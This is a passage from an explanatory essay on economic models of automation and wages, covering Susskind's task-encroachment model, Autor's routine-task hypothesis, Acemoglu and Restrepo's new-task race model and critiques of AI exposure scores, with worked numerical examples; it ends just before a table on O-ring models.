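If machines can use their own rules, people's ability to explain a task doesn't determine whether a machine can do it. Susskind proposes asking instead whether the task is routinisable, meaning whether somebody can compose a routine that would let a machine do it, even if the routine barely resembles what a person does. His new hypothesis is that machines replace workers in routinisable tasks and complement them in the others, and that the set of routinisable tasks changes over time.

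On the strong reading of the ALM hypothesis, machines can do the tasks for which people can state the rules they follow, while Susskind's hypothesis is that machines can do the tasks for which engineers can compose rules for a machine. The second set of tasks includes the first, because a machine could follow any procedure that a person has spelled out. If machines had to copy people, no other kind of procedure would be available and the two sets would be the same, which is why Susskind says that his version contains the ALM hypothesis as a special case. This also explains why the older hypothesis fitted the American data so well up to 1998, when most workplace computers still followed procedures that people had written out.

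Outside that special case, people's ability to explain a task is only one sign that a machine might do it, and if Ng's rule of thumb is right, that sign can even be misleading.

However, Susskind uses "routinisable" in two senses. In his thesis, where everything is routinisable in the limit, a task seems to qualify if any procedure for it exists, even one nobody has discovered. The set of routinisable tasks would then never change. In the later paper the set grows over time, so it can include only tasks for which engineers can find and run a procedure with the technology they have at the time. Much of the argument over whether his idea can be tested depends on which sense he means.

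### Where language models fit

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are harder to classify than Deep Blue because they learn from what people have written. During training, a model repeatedly predicts the next piece of a text, and the training software adjusts billions of numbers inside the model to improve its predictions. Remus and Levy show how software can pick up meaning from text by describing an older and simpler technique, latent semantic analysis, which counts which words occur in the same documents. If "automobile" and "vehicle" tend to appear with "safety", "braking" and "distance", the software treats them as close in meaning, although nobody has defined either word for it.

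Autor no longer thinks that tacit knowledge keeps machines out. He calls non-routine tasks the "Achilles' heel" of earlier computing and says that AI's capabilities are "precisely the inverse" (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger 2024). In *Applying AI to Rebuild Middle Class Jobs*, Autor (2024) writes that AI can combine information and rules "with acquired experience". The text that models learn from contains people's experience, so a model that writes a persuasive paragraph has learned from people what persuades them.

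But most writing records what people concluded, and much less of the thinking that led them there. A model has no obvious reason to fill that gap the way a person does, especially when it has read more than anybody could in a lifetime. Developers also train models on mathematics and programming problems by rewarding correct answers, whatever steps led to them, which is closer to the pragmatists' approach. So language models fit Autor's explanation better than Deep Blue does, but we don't need that explanation to account for what they can do.

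Machines that learn without human examples are better evidence for Susskind. AlphaZero, which the AI company DeepMind announced in 2017, learned chess by playing against itself and then beat the best existing chess program. It studied no human games, so it cannot have been uncovering anyone's tacit rules.

Language models also cast doubt on Remus and Levy's view that, at least at the time, unscripted conversation had too little structure for a computer to learn from data. These models are now best known for conversation. Remus and Levy could reply that conversation had enough structure after all, but then "routine" would mean little more than "something a machine has learned to do".

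### Hedged predictions and chosen examples

A defender of Autor and colleagues could say that Susskind has refuted something they never claimed. They wrote "at present", which left room for progress, as Susskind acknowledges in a footnote. He also quotes Autor in 2015 qualifying the argument from tacit knowledge with "or so the thinking has gone".

The best reply is that economists left the hedges out of their models and then drew reassuring conclusions about workers from those models. Autor wrote in 2015 that tasks that automation cannot take over are "generally complemented by it". This is good news for workers only if there are plenty of such tasks. The words "at present" also don't indicate what would move the boundary, or how far. Still, the hedges limit what Susskind can claim. He has overturned an assumption in economists' models and the reasoning behind it, but Autor and colleagues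 had not forecast that machines would never drive.

Susskind may also have picked his examples because machines had already mastered them. He responds that he took them from other people's lists. Autor and colleagues named driving, reading handwriting and medical diagnosis in 2003, long before anybody knew whether machines would master them. Open Letters Review quotes Susskind's claim in his 2020 book that machines can now do most of the non-routine tasks on the 2003 list.

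That is a fair defence for driving and handwriting. It is weaker for the restaurant tablets, which let customers do part of the waiter's job themselves. Autor and colleagues had already allowed that employers could get round a difficult task by changing how the work is done. His evidence on personal care is weaker still, consisting of a therapeutic toy seal called Paro, a robot called Pepper and a forecast that the market for nursing-care robots would grow 25-fold between 2015 and 2035. The paper does not discuss managing, selling or cleaning buildings, which Autor and colleagues also classed as non-routine in 2003. To show that no boundary will hold, one has to look at the whole list, including the tasks that people still do.

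### Whether the idea can be refuted

The most serious objection is that "routinisable" only relabels whatever machines have already learned to do. If a machine masters a task, Susskind can call the task routinisable, and if machines fail, he can say that nobody has found the routine yet. David Murphy, in Open Letters Review, complains that Susskind "will never be refuted", although Murphy is criticising the forecast that work will disappear. Remus and Levy make a similar complaint about the Susskinds' 2015 book, arguing that its appeal to an undefined future "defies proof or refutation" and so does not inform the debate.

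The charge is correct about the definition, because nobody could have used it in 2018 to predict which tasks machines would master by 2026. Susskind points to research by Erik Brynjolfsson and Tom Mitchell on what makes a task suitable for machine learning. Criteria of that kind can be tested, because forecasts based on them can turn out wrong. But those forecasts depend on the criteria, and the word "routinisable" adds nothing.

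Susskind's best reply is that the idea includes a claim that could have been false: people's inability to explain a task does not by itself keep machines from doing it. If that were wrong, engineers would have made little progress on driving, handwriting or conversation, however much data and computing power they used, but they made a great deal. The evidence for this claim is good enough to remove the reason Autor and colleagues gave for their boundary. There is much less support for his larger claim that no other boundary will take its place.

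Researchers could test the larger claim by choosing tasks in advance and setting a date. It would count against the claim if machines stayed well below an ordinary person at one of these tasks for decades while improving at most others, even though success was easy to measure, examples were plentiful and companies had spent heavily on it. One such task might be an oddity, but several that shared a feature, such as a need for delicate touch, would suggest a real boundary and a reason for it. If successful machines turned out to use human procedures, and got worse whenever engineers let them depart from those procedures, Autor's explanation would be the better one.

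## How a moving boundary affects wages in Susskind's model

If machines keep taking over human tasks without limit, wages could rise or fall, depending on whether machines complement human workers more than they substitute for them. Susskind's July 2017 paper, *A Model of Technological Unemployment*, sets out conditions under which wages fall to zero. That result depends on a few assumptions, some of which matter far more than others.

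### The task spectrum

Susskind arranges the tasks that people and machines compete for along a task spectrum, from simple to complex, and gives each one a number i between 0 and 1. A(i) is the amount of task i that a worker completes, divided by the amount that one unit of machinery completes in the same time. He assumes that A rises with i, so machines compare least well with people at the complex end, where he puts work that draws on creativity, problem-solving and dealing with people. Machines may still be better than people at every task.

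Employers choose whichever is cheaper. If a worker costs w and a machine rents for R, they hire the worker when A(i) is at least w/R. Because A rises along the line, machines do every task to the left of a single cut-off and people do every task to the right.

The cut-off therefore depends on prices as well as ability. A capable machine does few tasks if it is expensive to rent, which is why people still fold laundry. If wages fall, people regain some tasks near the cut-off, even though the machines are as capable as before.

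The idea of a moving boundary comes from international trade theory. In 1977 Rudi Dornbusch, Stanley Fischer and Paul Samuelson modelled two countries that divide a continuous range of goods between them. Each makes the goods in which it has a comparative advantage, and relative wages determine where the boundary falls. In 2011, as Acemoglu and colleagues recount, Acemoglu and Autor combined this model with earlier work on tasks. They replaced the countries with low-, middle- and high-skilled workers, and allowed machines to take over some of the workers' tasks. Susskind credits both models, and in his version machines in effect replace one of the two countries.

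### Traditional and advanced capital

In Acemoglu and Autor's model, a better machine both displaces people and makes them more valuable, which makes it hard to tell how much each effect contributes. Susskind separates the effects by assuming two kinds of capital. Traditional capital does tasks that people never do and makes the people who work alongside it more productive. Advanced capital competes with people for the tasks they do.

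Every good requires one task of each kind. To deliver parcels, for example, a company needs a van, which is traditional capital, and something to drive it, which could be a person or a computer. The output of good i is

x(i) = z₁(i)^ψ · z₂(i)^(1−ψ)

where z₁ is the contested task (the driving), z₂ is the task done by traditional capital, and ψ, a number between 0 and 1, is the fraction of spending on the good that pays for the contested task.

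In Susskind's model, improvements in traditional capital raise wages and both kinds of rent in the same proportion and leave the cut-off unchanged. A better van, for example, makes driving more valuable whether a person or a machine does it. Susskind therefore accepts Autor's point that automation generally complements the tasks it cannot take over, but he disputes the assumption that people will always do those tasks.

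To find the cut-off, he assumes that people spend the same amount on every good. If total income is Y and machines do the contested tasks up to point i, advanced capital earns ψiY and workers earn ψ(1 − i)Y. The remaining (1 − ψ)Y goes to the owners of traditional capital. With K units of advanced capital and L workers, dividing each group's income by its size gives the wage relative to the machine rent. At the cut-off, where employers are indifferent between a worker and a machine, this ratio must also equal A(i):

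A(i) = w/R = ((1 − i)/i) · (K/L)

The labour share, the fraction of national income paid to workers, is ψ(1 − i) and shrinks whenever the cut-off moves to the right.

### A worked example

Suppose ψ is 0.5, there is one unit of advanced capital for each worker, and A(i) = 0.5 + i. A worker then does half as much as a machine at the simplest task and one and a half times as much at the most complex. The equation becomes 0.5 + i = (1 − i)/i, which gives i = 0.5, so people and machines each do half of the contested tasks. With the amount of traditional capital held constant, the table shows what happens if machines become twice as productive at every task, and then if there are also twice as many of them.

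| | At the start | Machines twice as productive | Twice as productive and twice as many |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-off | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Wage relative to machine rent | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| Labour share | 25% | 18% | 12% |
| Total output | 100 | 122 | 155 |
| Real wage (what a worker's pay can buy) | 100 | 88 | 74 |

When machine productivity doubles, A falls to between 0.25 and 0.75. One machine now gets more done than one worker at every task on the line, but people still do 36 per cent of the tasks because of comparative advantage. Output rises by 22 per cent, but the labour share falls by more than a quarter, so the real wage drops by 12 per cent.

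The ratio of the wage to the machine rent falls to 0.57, then recovers to 0.63 as more machines are added, which makes each one less scarce and lowers its rent. In his thesis, Susskind finds that a single advance in machine productivity has an ambiguous effect on this ratio once people have had time to invest, because better machines lower it and a larger number of machines raises it. The ratio is a poor guide to living standards, since in this example it recovers while the real wage keeps falling.

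### Why wages fall to zero

Susskind then lets the model run over time. Machine productivity grows at a constant rate forever, and households save part of their income and invest it in more advanced capital. The amount of traditional capital never changes, and people never become more productive at their tasks.

Susskind proves that this economy can settle into steady growth only when the cut-off reaches 1 and machines do everything. For the cut-off to stay below 1, the number of machines would have to shrink as each one improved. But improving machines are a good investment, so households buy more of them, and the cut-off keeps moving closer to 1 without quite reaching it.

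The number of tasks left for people does not by itself explain why pay disappears, since a few remaining tasks could in principle pay well. Pay disappears because there is a ceiling on it. No employer will pay a worker more than it would cost to rent machines to do the same work, so the wage for task i cannot exceed R · A(i). Even at the most complex task it cannot exceed R · A(1). As machines improve and people do not, A(1) falls towards zero. Wages could escape only if the machine rent rose as fast as machine productivity, and in this model the rent settles at

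R = ρ + (ψ/(1 − ψ)) · g

where ρ measures how impatient households are to consume and g is the growth rate of machine productivity. A constant rent multiplied by a ratio that falls to zero is zero.

Susskind could not solve for the whole path with algebra, so he simulated it. He set ψ at 0.5, ρ at 0.02 and g at 0.05, which gives a long-run machine rent of 0.07. He used 50 units of labour, each with a productivity of 40, while machine productivity at the simplest task started at 10 and grew by 5 per cent a period. A machine catches up with a worker at that task after about 28 periods, and after 100 it does about 37 times as much as the worker. At a rent of 0.07, the ceiling on a worker's pay for the task is by then about 0.002 units of output. The ceiling is almost the same for the hardest task, because Susskind keeps the gap between a machine's productivity at easy and hard tasks fixed while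 the overall level grows. In the simulation, the cut-off rises steadily towards 1 and the wage declines towards zero.

Susskind warns in a footnote that the simulation "is not robust to all parameterisations", meaning that it does not work for every choice of numbers. The warning applies to how wages move over time, not to the long-run outcome, which he derives separately. The model is not a reliable guide to whether wages would fall over decades or centuries, partly because its periods don't correspond to years in any measured economy.

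The title also uses "unemployment" in an unusual sense. Workers in the model accept any wage, so everyone who wants a job always has one, but at lower and lower pay. In a real economy, people would stop looking for work, or governments would step in, long before wages approached zero.

Total consumption grows throughout. In the limit, with ψ at 0.5, half of all income goes to the owners of advanced capital and half to the owners of traditional capital. Whether anyone is poor depends on who owns that capital, and Susskind concludes that this question becomes increasingly important. The model can't be used to answer it, because for simplicity he treats all households as a single consumer who owns everything.

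### Spending, new tasks and a small human remainder

People in the model always divide their spending among goods in the same proportions. This rules out a shift in spending, which economists who expect workers to do well often predict. Others simply expect spending to grow, but growth alone does not help workers in this model. In the worked example, output rises by 55 per cent while wages fall. Susskind takes the motto of his thesis, "Demand for commodities is not demand for labour," from John Stuart Mill.

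A shift in spending can help or hurt workers, depending on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily people switch to a good when its price falls relative to others. At an elasticity of 1, the case in the main model, people buy enough more of the cheaper good to keep their spending on it constant. Above 1, they spend more on the goods that machines have made cheaper. Susskind simulated a doubling of machine productivity with an elasticity of 10 and found that relative wages fell further than in the main model. Below 1, more of people's money goes to goods that humans still make, which offsets some of the harm to workers. William Baumol described a similar pattern in 1967, in which workers move towards the activities where productivity grows most slowly.

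Tastes may also change as people get richer. Susskind shows that if spending shifts strongly enough towards goods that require complex tasks, the wages of high-skilled workers can rise relative to the machine rent after an advance in technology, though nothing in the model makes this likely. No change in spending removes the ceiling on pay, which depends only on what it would cost to use machines instead.

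The line of tasks also has a fixed length. If employers kept adding complex tasks at the human end as fast as machines advanced from the other end, the cut-off need not get any closer to the human end. The argument that new tasks will keep people employed is based on this possibility.

The zero-wage result is most sensitive to the claim that machines can do every task on the line. Suppose that ψ is 0.5 and that machines can never do the most complex 5 per cent of tasks. The cut-off would approach 0.95, and the labour share would settle at 2.5 per cent. But there would be no ceiling on pay for the remaining tasks. If people kept spending a constant fraction of their income on the goods those tasks produce, wages would eventually rise without limit, because labour would receive 2.5 per cent of an income that grows without limit.

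In this model, wages would grow forever if a permanent boundary protected even one task in twenty, but would vanish if there were no such boundary. The wage forecast therefore depends heavily on whether any boundary lasts, and Susskind's case against a lasting boundary is weaker than his case against the boundary between routine and non-routine tasks. A forecaster who thinks machines are 90 per cent likely to do everything eventually cannot get a reasonable wage forecast by assuming that they will do 90 per cent of everything.

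### Caselli and Manning's opposite result

In *Robot Arithmetic* (2019), the economists Francesco Caselli and Alan Manning argue nearly the opposite, that new technology is unlikely to make all workers worse off. They also find that it will raise the average wage if investment goods, such as machines and buildings, become cheaper relative to consumer goods, which the data suggest has been happening.

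An earlier version of the paper, by Caselli and Manning (2017), assumes that doubling all inputs doubles output, markets are competitive, and the interest rate stays constant. It also assumes that labour is the only input in fixed supply, since people can always build more machines. Under these conditions, at least one type of worker must gain from any improvement in technology, whether or not investment goods become cheaper. If workers can move freely between occupations, all of them gain, because wages in different occupations then rise or fall together. Otherwise, many workers may lose even while the average wage rises.

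The main idea is older. According to Digitopoly's *An old result on automation and wages* (2019), Herbert Simon published a simple version in 1965. Suppose that making one unit of a good, which sells for 1, takes a units of labour and b units of capital. If the interest rate is r and capital costs 1 + r per unit used, competition ensures that

w · a + (1 + r) · b = 1

If the interest rate is 5 per cent and a good that sells for 1 takes 0.5 units of labour and 0.4 of capital to make, capital costs 0.42. That leaves 0.58 for labour, so the wage is 1.16. Suppose a new technique relies heavily on robots and uses only 0.1 units of labour but 0.7 of capital. At the old wage, the good would cost 0.85 to make this way, so producers adopt the technique and compete for workers until the profit is gone. Capital now costs 0.735, which leaves 0.265 for 0.1 units of labour, so the wage rises to 2.65. Labour's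 share of the price falls from 58 per cent to 26.5 per cent, but the wage more than doubles.

Workers get the gain because labour is the only input that nobody can produce more of. Investors get none of it, since they will supply as much capital as producers want at 5 per cent interest. Workers could lose if the new demand for capital drove up the interest rate, but in this example the rate would have to rise above 26 per cent before the wage fell below 1.16. Caselli and Manning see no clear reason why technology would raise the interest rate. The economist Ben Moll, commenting on the Digitopoly post, replied that he and two colleagues had overturned the result by assuming that investors supply more capital only at a higher return.

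Susskind gets a different answer because his model fixes the stock of traditional capital. Labour is therefore not the only input that people cannot produce more of, and the owners of traditional capital collect gains that would otherwise go to workers. The model has competitive markets, and doubling all its inputs doubles output. Its machine rent also settles at a constant level, so a rising interest rate does not explain the difference. Caselli and Manning allow for a fixed input other than labour, with the example of a rare earth needed to make robots. Susskind's assumption suits land or rare minerals much better than vans and office buildings, which people build all the time.

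### If traditional capital can grow

The same encroachment can accompany lower or higher wages, depending on whether the stock of traditional capital, which people and machines both work with, can grow. In the worked example, with that stock fixed, doubling machine productivity cut the real wage by 12 per cent. If investors had added enough traditional capital to keep its rent at the original level, the stock would have grown by 48 per cent and the real wage would have risen by about 8 per cent. In both cases, the cut-off moves to 0.64 and the labour share falls to 18 per cent.

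Berg, Buffie and Zanna (2018), in *Should We Fear the Robot Revolution?*, found the same reversal in a larger model adjusted to match American data. In their main version, robots compete with all workers at all tasks but are not perfect substitutes for them. The researchers tried three combinations of how easily robots replace people and how much robots improve. The real wage ended up 9 to 11 per cent lower when traditional capital was held fixed, and 8 to 24 per cent higher when investors could add to it.

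The higher wages took a long time to arrive. In the most favourable of the three cases, robots became three times as productive, and investors at first moved money out of traditional capital to buy them. Wages stayed below their original level for 20 years, and labour's share of income eventually fell from 61 to 44 per cent. In other cases, wages stayed low for 50 years or more. When Berg and colleagues assumed that robots replace only low-skilled workers, those workers' wages fell by 26 to 56 per cent in the long run, even though traditional capital could grow.

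They also modelled robots as perfect substitutes for people. Both kinds of capital then grew for ever, but wages fell and never returned to their original level, so letting traditional capital expand no longer made up for workers' losses.

Simon's equation shows why. Suppose the new technique uses 0.7 units of capital and no labour. At 5 per cent interest, it costs 0.735 to make something that sells for 1, and raising wages cannot remove the profit because the technique employs nobody. Instead, producers compete for capital until its return reaches 43 per cent and the profit disappears. Workers can still find jobs using the old technique, but its 0.4 units of capital now cost 0.57. That leaves 0.43 for half a unit of labour, so the wage falls from 1.16 to 0.86. If the new technique improved until it needed only 0.4 units of capital, the wage would be zero.

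The same thing would happen in Susskind's model if investors could build both kinds of capital from the same goods. With ψ at 0.5, a fourfold increase in machine productivity would double the return on capital and halve the ceiling on wages. Caselli and Manning acknowledge this limit to their result. They write that if robots became identical to people or better, labour would no longer be a fixed input, and wages and the prices of all goods would fall to zero, in what they call an economy of "total abundance". Their method compares economies that have settled down, so it cannot show what workers would live on during the transition.

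## The view that new tasks will keep people employed

The set of tasks in Susskind's model never changes, so every task that machines take over leaves fewer for people. In *The Race between Man and Machine* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2018), new tasks replace old ones. Tasks lie along a line, and machines take over existing tasks at one end while companies invent new tasks for people at the other. If both happen at the same speed, task encroachment can continue forever without leaving fewer tasks for people.

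The model may also explain why earlier alarms were wrong. The economist Wassily Leontief, who compared workers to the horses that engines had made redundant, wrote in 1952 that he could not see new industries employing everybody who wanted a job. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2016) argue in *The race between machines and humans* that Leontief overlooked the new tasks that arrive with new machines. Railways replaced stagecoaches and cranes replaced dock workers, but these changes also created work for engineers, machinists, repairers, conductors and modern managers.

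### How the race works

The line runs from N − 1 to N, where N is the most complex task anyone has invented so far. Machines do the tasks up to the cut-off, I, and people do the rest. Automation raises I. A new task raises N and pushes the oldest task off the other end, so the line always has a length of 1. In the simplest version, where people spend the same amount on every task, the labour share is

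s = N − I

and the average wage is the labour share multiplied by output per worker:

w = s · Y/L

Suppose people do 60 per cent of all tasks and machines then take over another 5 per cent of all tasks. The labour share falls from 60 to 55 per cent, which Acemoglu and Restrepo call the displacement effect. Machines also make production cheaper and raise output, which Acemoglu and Restrepo call the productivity effect. In this example, output per worker has to rise by more than 9 per cent to keep the wage from falling. A machine that costs only slightly less than the worker it replaces will not raise output that much, so it can hurt workers more than a much cheaper machine would.

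New tasks bring the labour share back up, which is called the reinstatement effect. Growth is balanced when new tasks are created as fast as old ones are automated, so that N and I rise at the same rate. The labour share then stays constant, and wages keep rising because people are more productive at the newer tasks. In Susskind's model, wages face a ceiling because a machine could do even the hardest task ever more cheaply. There is no such ceiling here, because machines cannot do each new task when it first appears.

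Balanced growth is consistent with a century of rapid technological change in which labour's share of national income stayed roughly constant. Keynes called this stability "a bit of a miracle" in 1939.

### Why companies would invent work for people

Acemoglu and Restrepo argue that wages keep the creation of new tasks in step with automation. Nothing would do so if new tasks appeared by luck. Suppose a company can pay its researchers either to automate an existing task or to invent a new one that only a person can do. The new task would produce output worth 24 an hour. The table shows the hourly profit from each choice at different costs.

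| | Worker costs 20, machine 15 | Worker costs 17, machine 15 | Worker costs 17, machine 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Automate the existing task** | 5 | 2 | 12 |
| **Invent a new task** | 4 | 7 | 7 |

At the start, automation is more profitable than inventing a new task. As companies automate, they need fewer workers and the wage drops. By the time the wage reaches 17, inventing the new task is more profitable, so research shifts towards it, and hiring for new tasks raises the wage again. But if machines become much cheaper, automation becomes more profitable again, and the wage has to fall below 14.50 before companies go back to inventing new tasks for people.

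In the full model, the correction fails if machines are cheap enough relative to labour in the long run. Companies then automate every task, and workers end up impoverished. This outcome is called the "horse equilibrium", after Leontief's comparison of workers to horses.

Workers can also lose ground permanently without reaching that extreme. A burst of automation corrects itself as long as it doesn't become harder to invent new tasks relative to automating existing ones. If automation becomes permanently easier by comparison, the economy settles into a state with worse prospects for labour. Acemoglu and Restrepo also expect companies to automate more than is good for society, because some workers earn more than they could elsewhere. A company saves that premium when it replaces them, but society gains nothing from the saving. In a research brief about the model, they write that there is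 "no guarantee" that the self-correcting force is powerful enough.

### New work since 1940

New kinds of work have appeared on a large scale. In *New Frontiers*, Autor, Chin and colleagues (2024) built a database of the job titles that entered US census records over eight decades, and found that most people now work in specialties that appeared after 1940. The investment company Apollo titled its chart of this share *60% of today’s workers are employed in occupations that didn’t exist in 1940* (2024). "Occupations" overstates the result, because an old occupation can contain many new specialties. A nurse who gives a treatment invented in 1990 may be doing new work, although nursing is much older.

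The researchers also used patents to separate inventions that automate an occupation's tasks from inventions that add to what the occupation produces. New job titles followed inventions that added to an occupation's output and increases in demand for its services. Automation slowed the arrival of new titles and reduced demand for workers. Many occupations experienced both kinds of invention at once. According to *New Frontiers*, the harm from automation has grown over the last four decades, while the benefit from the other inventions has not.

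Employment has also grown faster in occupations with more new job titles. Acemoglu and Restrepo compared 330 American occupations from 1980 to 2007, using data assembled by the economist Jeffrey Lin. When an occupation's share of new titles was 10 percentage points higher at the start of a decade, its employment grew about 5 per cent faster over the next ten years. The two economists attribute about half of all employment growth in the period to the extra growth of occupations with new titles. That estimate is probably too high, because rising demand itself produces new titles, so some of these occupations would have grown anyway.

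New tasks also seem to raise pay. Comparing groups of American workers, Acemoglu and colleagues found that when a group gained 10 per cent more tasks through new work, its wages rose by 8.5 per cent and its hours of work by 26 per cent relative to other groups. They distinguish new tasks from tools that make people better at the tasks they already have. A better drill can lower a driller's wage if customers don't want many more holes, whereas a new task always raises pay in their model. However, the estimates compare groups with one another, so they cannot show whether workers as a whole gained.

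### The balance since the 1980s

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, broke down the growth of labour demand in the United States, measured by total wages, to see whether automation was displacing labour faster than new tasks were reinstating it. For each industry, they estimated how much of the change in labour's share could have come from changes in the prices of labour and capital, and attributed the rest to changes in tasks. They counted an unexplained fall in labour's share over five years as displacement and an unexplained rise as reinstatement.

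Between 1947 and 1987, displacement reduced labour demand by about 0.48 per cent a year and reinstatement raised it by 0.47 per cent, almost exactly the balance required in the model. Between 1987 and 2017, displacement rose to 0.70 per cent a year and reinstatement fell to 0.35 per cent. Over those thirty years, the gap reduced labour demand by about 10 per cent. Productivity also grew more slowly, so it offset less of the loss.

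The new tasks in these figures were inferred from labour's share of income, not observed directly. If companies gained the power to raise prices, for example, labour's share would fall and the method would count the fall as automation. If an industry automated old tasks and invented new ones in the same five years, the method would show only the net effect. But *New Frontiers* uses job titles and patents instead of labour shares, and it also finds that the balance has shifted against workers since about 1980.

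The shift did not cause mass unemployment. Autor and Salomons (2018), in *Is Automation Labor Share–Displacing?*, extended their earlier study of productivity and jobs in 19 developed countries, using data on 28 industries. Because booming sales can themselves raise an industry's productivity, they avoided confusing cause and effect by replacing each industry's productivity growth with the average for the same industry in other countries. They then traced how productivity growth affected the industry itself, its customers and suppliers, and total demand.

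As before, job gains elsewhere outweighed the losses in industries with faster productivity growth. Labour's share of income also fell in those industries, and no gain elsewhere made up for that. Across the 19 countries, the labour share rose by about 0.5 per cent a year in the 1970s, then fell by 0.5 per cent a year in the 1980s, 0.3 in the 1990s and 0.9 in the 2000s. Autor and Salomons can explain a substantial part of the fall, but not why it sped up after 2000.

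Industrial robots did reduce employment, according to another study by Acemoglu and Restrepo. They compared areas of the United States whose industries used many robots with areas whose industries used few, between 1990 and 2007. Susskind reports their finding that one more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of the population in work by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42 per cent. If about 60 per cent of adults have jobs, there are roughly 1,670 adults for every thousand workers, so each robot eliminated about three jobs.

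These estimates cover the whole country. Comparing places isn't enough to produce them, because cheaper goods from a town with robots benefit people elsewhere, so Acemoglu and Restrepo had to use a model to add those gains. Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels used the same robot data to compare industries across countries, mostly in Europe, and found higher wages and no measurable effect on total hours of work. Even if the American result is right, it concerns a single technology. The race model is consistent with robots destroying jobs, provided that other inventions create enough new ones.

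### The superiority assumption

Susskind accepts that new tasks helped workers in the past, but he argues that a new task helps them only if they can do it at a lower cost than a machine. He uses the term "superiority assumption" for the belief that they always can. Acemoglu and Restrepo build this assumption into their model by defining the newest tasks as ones in which people have the comparative advantage.

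In the table above, the new task earned a profit of 7 an hour with a worker paid 17. If a machine costing 5 an hour could do the task equally well, the company's profit would rise to 19 an hour. Inventing the task would still be worthwhile, but nobody would get a job from it unless the wage fell below 5.

Growing demand for new kinds of goods does not guarantee work either. Susskind illustrates how this might look with the most valuable American company at two dates. In 1964 it was the telephone company AT&T, with 758,611 employees, and in 2018 it was Apple, with 132,000. This is weak evidence, because Apple's headcount leaves out the people outside the company who assemble its phones and write apps for them. The most valuable company is also a poor guide to the rest of the economy, where employment grew greatly over those decades.

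Susskind's reply about horses is stronger. Acemoglu and Restrepo say that people, unlike horses, can move to new and complex activities. But horses, too, became cheap when engines replaced them, and by the model's logic their low price should have encouraged companies to invent new tasks for them, which did not happen. Susskind argues that machines had caught up with everything useful a horse could do, so no price was low enough to make horses worth employing on the old scale. He thinks it is reasonable to assume that companies can still find new tasks for people, but that this assumption becomes less safe with each ability machines acquire.

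### How people differ from horses

Comparative advantage does not distinguish people from horses as clearly as Acemoglu and Restrepo suggest. A horse beside a tractor still has a comparative advantage in something, since there must be some task at which its disadvantage is smallest. But horses had no task worth more than their feed and stabling. Leontief's comparison is therefore about whether workers would earn enough to live on.

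The best defence of this view is that people have a much wider range of abilities than horses. Most working horses pulled or carried things, and engines that could do both replaced them almost completely. A farm worker who lost a job to a harvester could learn to drive a bus or keep accounts. To replace people as completely, machines would have to surpass them at learning unfamiliar work, as well as at the work they already do. People's wider abilities make that outcome harder to reach, but do not rule it out unless machines cannot learn such work.

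People can also protect themselves in ways that horses could not, by owning the machines and by voting for taxes and rules that favour human work. Acemoglu and Restrepo's finding that markets automate too much gives governments an economic reason to adopt such policies. Customers may also want a person to cook their meal or care for them when they are ill, as Susskind acknowledges. These differences protect work through politics and customers' preferences, whereas the race model was supposed to show that companies would create work in pursuit of profit.

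### How long a new task stays with people

Even if people do every new task first, the race also depends on how long they keep it. Suppose new tasks arrive at a steady rate v, measured as a fraction of the line each year, and machines take over each task T years after its invention. The part of the line that people work on is then

N − I = v · T

If new tasks make up 2 per cent of all tasks each year and people keep each one for 30 years, people do 60 per cent of all tasks. If machines take over each new task after only 10 years, people do 20 per cent, and companies would have to invent tasks three times as fast to keep the figure at 60 per cent. The labour share could therefore fall even during a boom in new kinds of work.

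Acemoglu and Restrepo give a reason to expect some delay before machines take over new tasks. These tasks are complex at first and become standardised over time, until less skilled workers can do them. In the past, engineers also had to design a machine or write a program for each task before they could automate it. A general-purpose AI system that can follow written instructions may need much less preparation and could start on some new tasks as soon as people do.

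Work on AI itself shows people losing new tasks and gaining others. In the early 2020s, chatbot developers hired people to choose the better of two answers, and trained models on their choices. In December 2022 the AI company Anthropic described a method in which a model, rather than people, made these choices about harmful answers. By 2025 AI companies were paying doctors, lawyers and scientists to write and grade much harder material. The simplest version of the task was purely human work for only a few years before more complex versions replaced it, much as the race model predicts. But the new versions need specialists, so they provide little work for most of the people who did the old one.

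Counts of job titles would include the specialists as new work for people, but they would miss any new task that software did from the start, because the census records only people's jobs. The evidence since 1940 can therefore show that people found new work, but not what fraction of all new tasks went to them. If AI began to take most new tasks immediately, the first sign in these records would be new titles appearing more slowly, but that could also happen because companies invented less.

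## The view that jobs are more than lists of tasks

The models described so far treat a job as a set of tasks that an employer can hand to machines one at a time without affecting the others. Several economists think this is wrong for most jobs. If tasks depend on one another, a machine that can do 80 per cent of a job's tasks does not remove 80 per cent of the work, and it may even raise the pay of the person who does the rest.

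### What exposure scores count

Researchers often measure how much AI could affect work by scoring how "exposed" each occupation is. In the best-known study, Tyna Eloundou and three co-authors counted a task as directly exposed if a language model, or software built on one, could at least halve the time a person needs for it. They found that around 80 per cent of American workers could have at least a tenth of their tasks affected, and about 19 per cent could have at least half affected. Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, complains that people hear "80% exposed" and picture 80 per cent of the job disappearing, although the scores show only where AI could be used.

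Radiology is a reason not to read the scores that way. In a post that Willison (2025) quoted, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan observed that the number of radiologists was still growing, although he knew of no identified task at which they beat AI. He suspected that the task model seems plausible mainly for jobs we don't understand well, since few people could divide their own job into tasks and believe that automating each one would automate the whole job. The count of tasks was a poor guide to employment in radiology, even if the number of radiologists grew for other reasons, such as rising demand for scans, or researchers hadn't tested the tasks at which radiologists are better.

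Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, criticised task models on two grounds in a 2025 lecture. In *Is the Dividing Line between AI Automation and Labour Clear?*, Gans (2025) accuses Susskind of a "Lump of AI" fallacy, the assumption that AI benefits only its owners, so workers have to find new tasks. He cites Herbert Simon's argument that cheaper production raises wages as long as the interest rate stays constant. The charge is not quite fair, because Susskind's complementing force is a benefit that workers get from machines without changing tasks. The two actually disagree about how long that benefit lasts.

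Gans also criticizes task models for assuming that AI does the whole of a task. Someone who uses a chatbot to write a letter first decides that a letter is needed and tells the chatbot what to write. A survey would record that AI can write letters, even though the chatbot did only the middle of the task.

### One weak step

In 1993, the economist Michael Kremer published the main theory of how tasks depend on one another. He named it after the O-ring, a rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986, although the shuttle's other parts were working. In an O-ring model, a product's quality is the quality of each step in making it, multiplied together, so one bad step spoils good work on all the others.

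The table shows how often a whole job succeeds if every step has to go right and failures are independent of one another.

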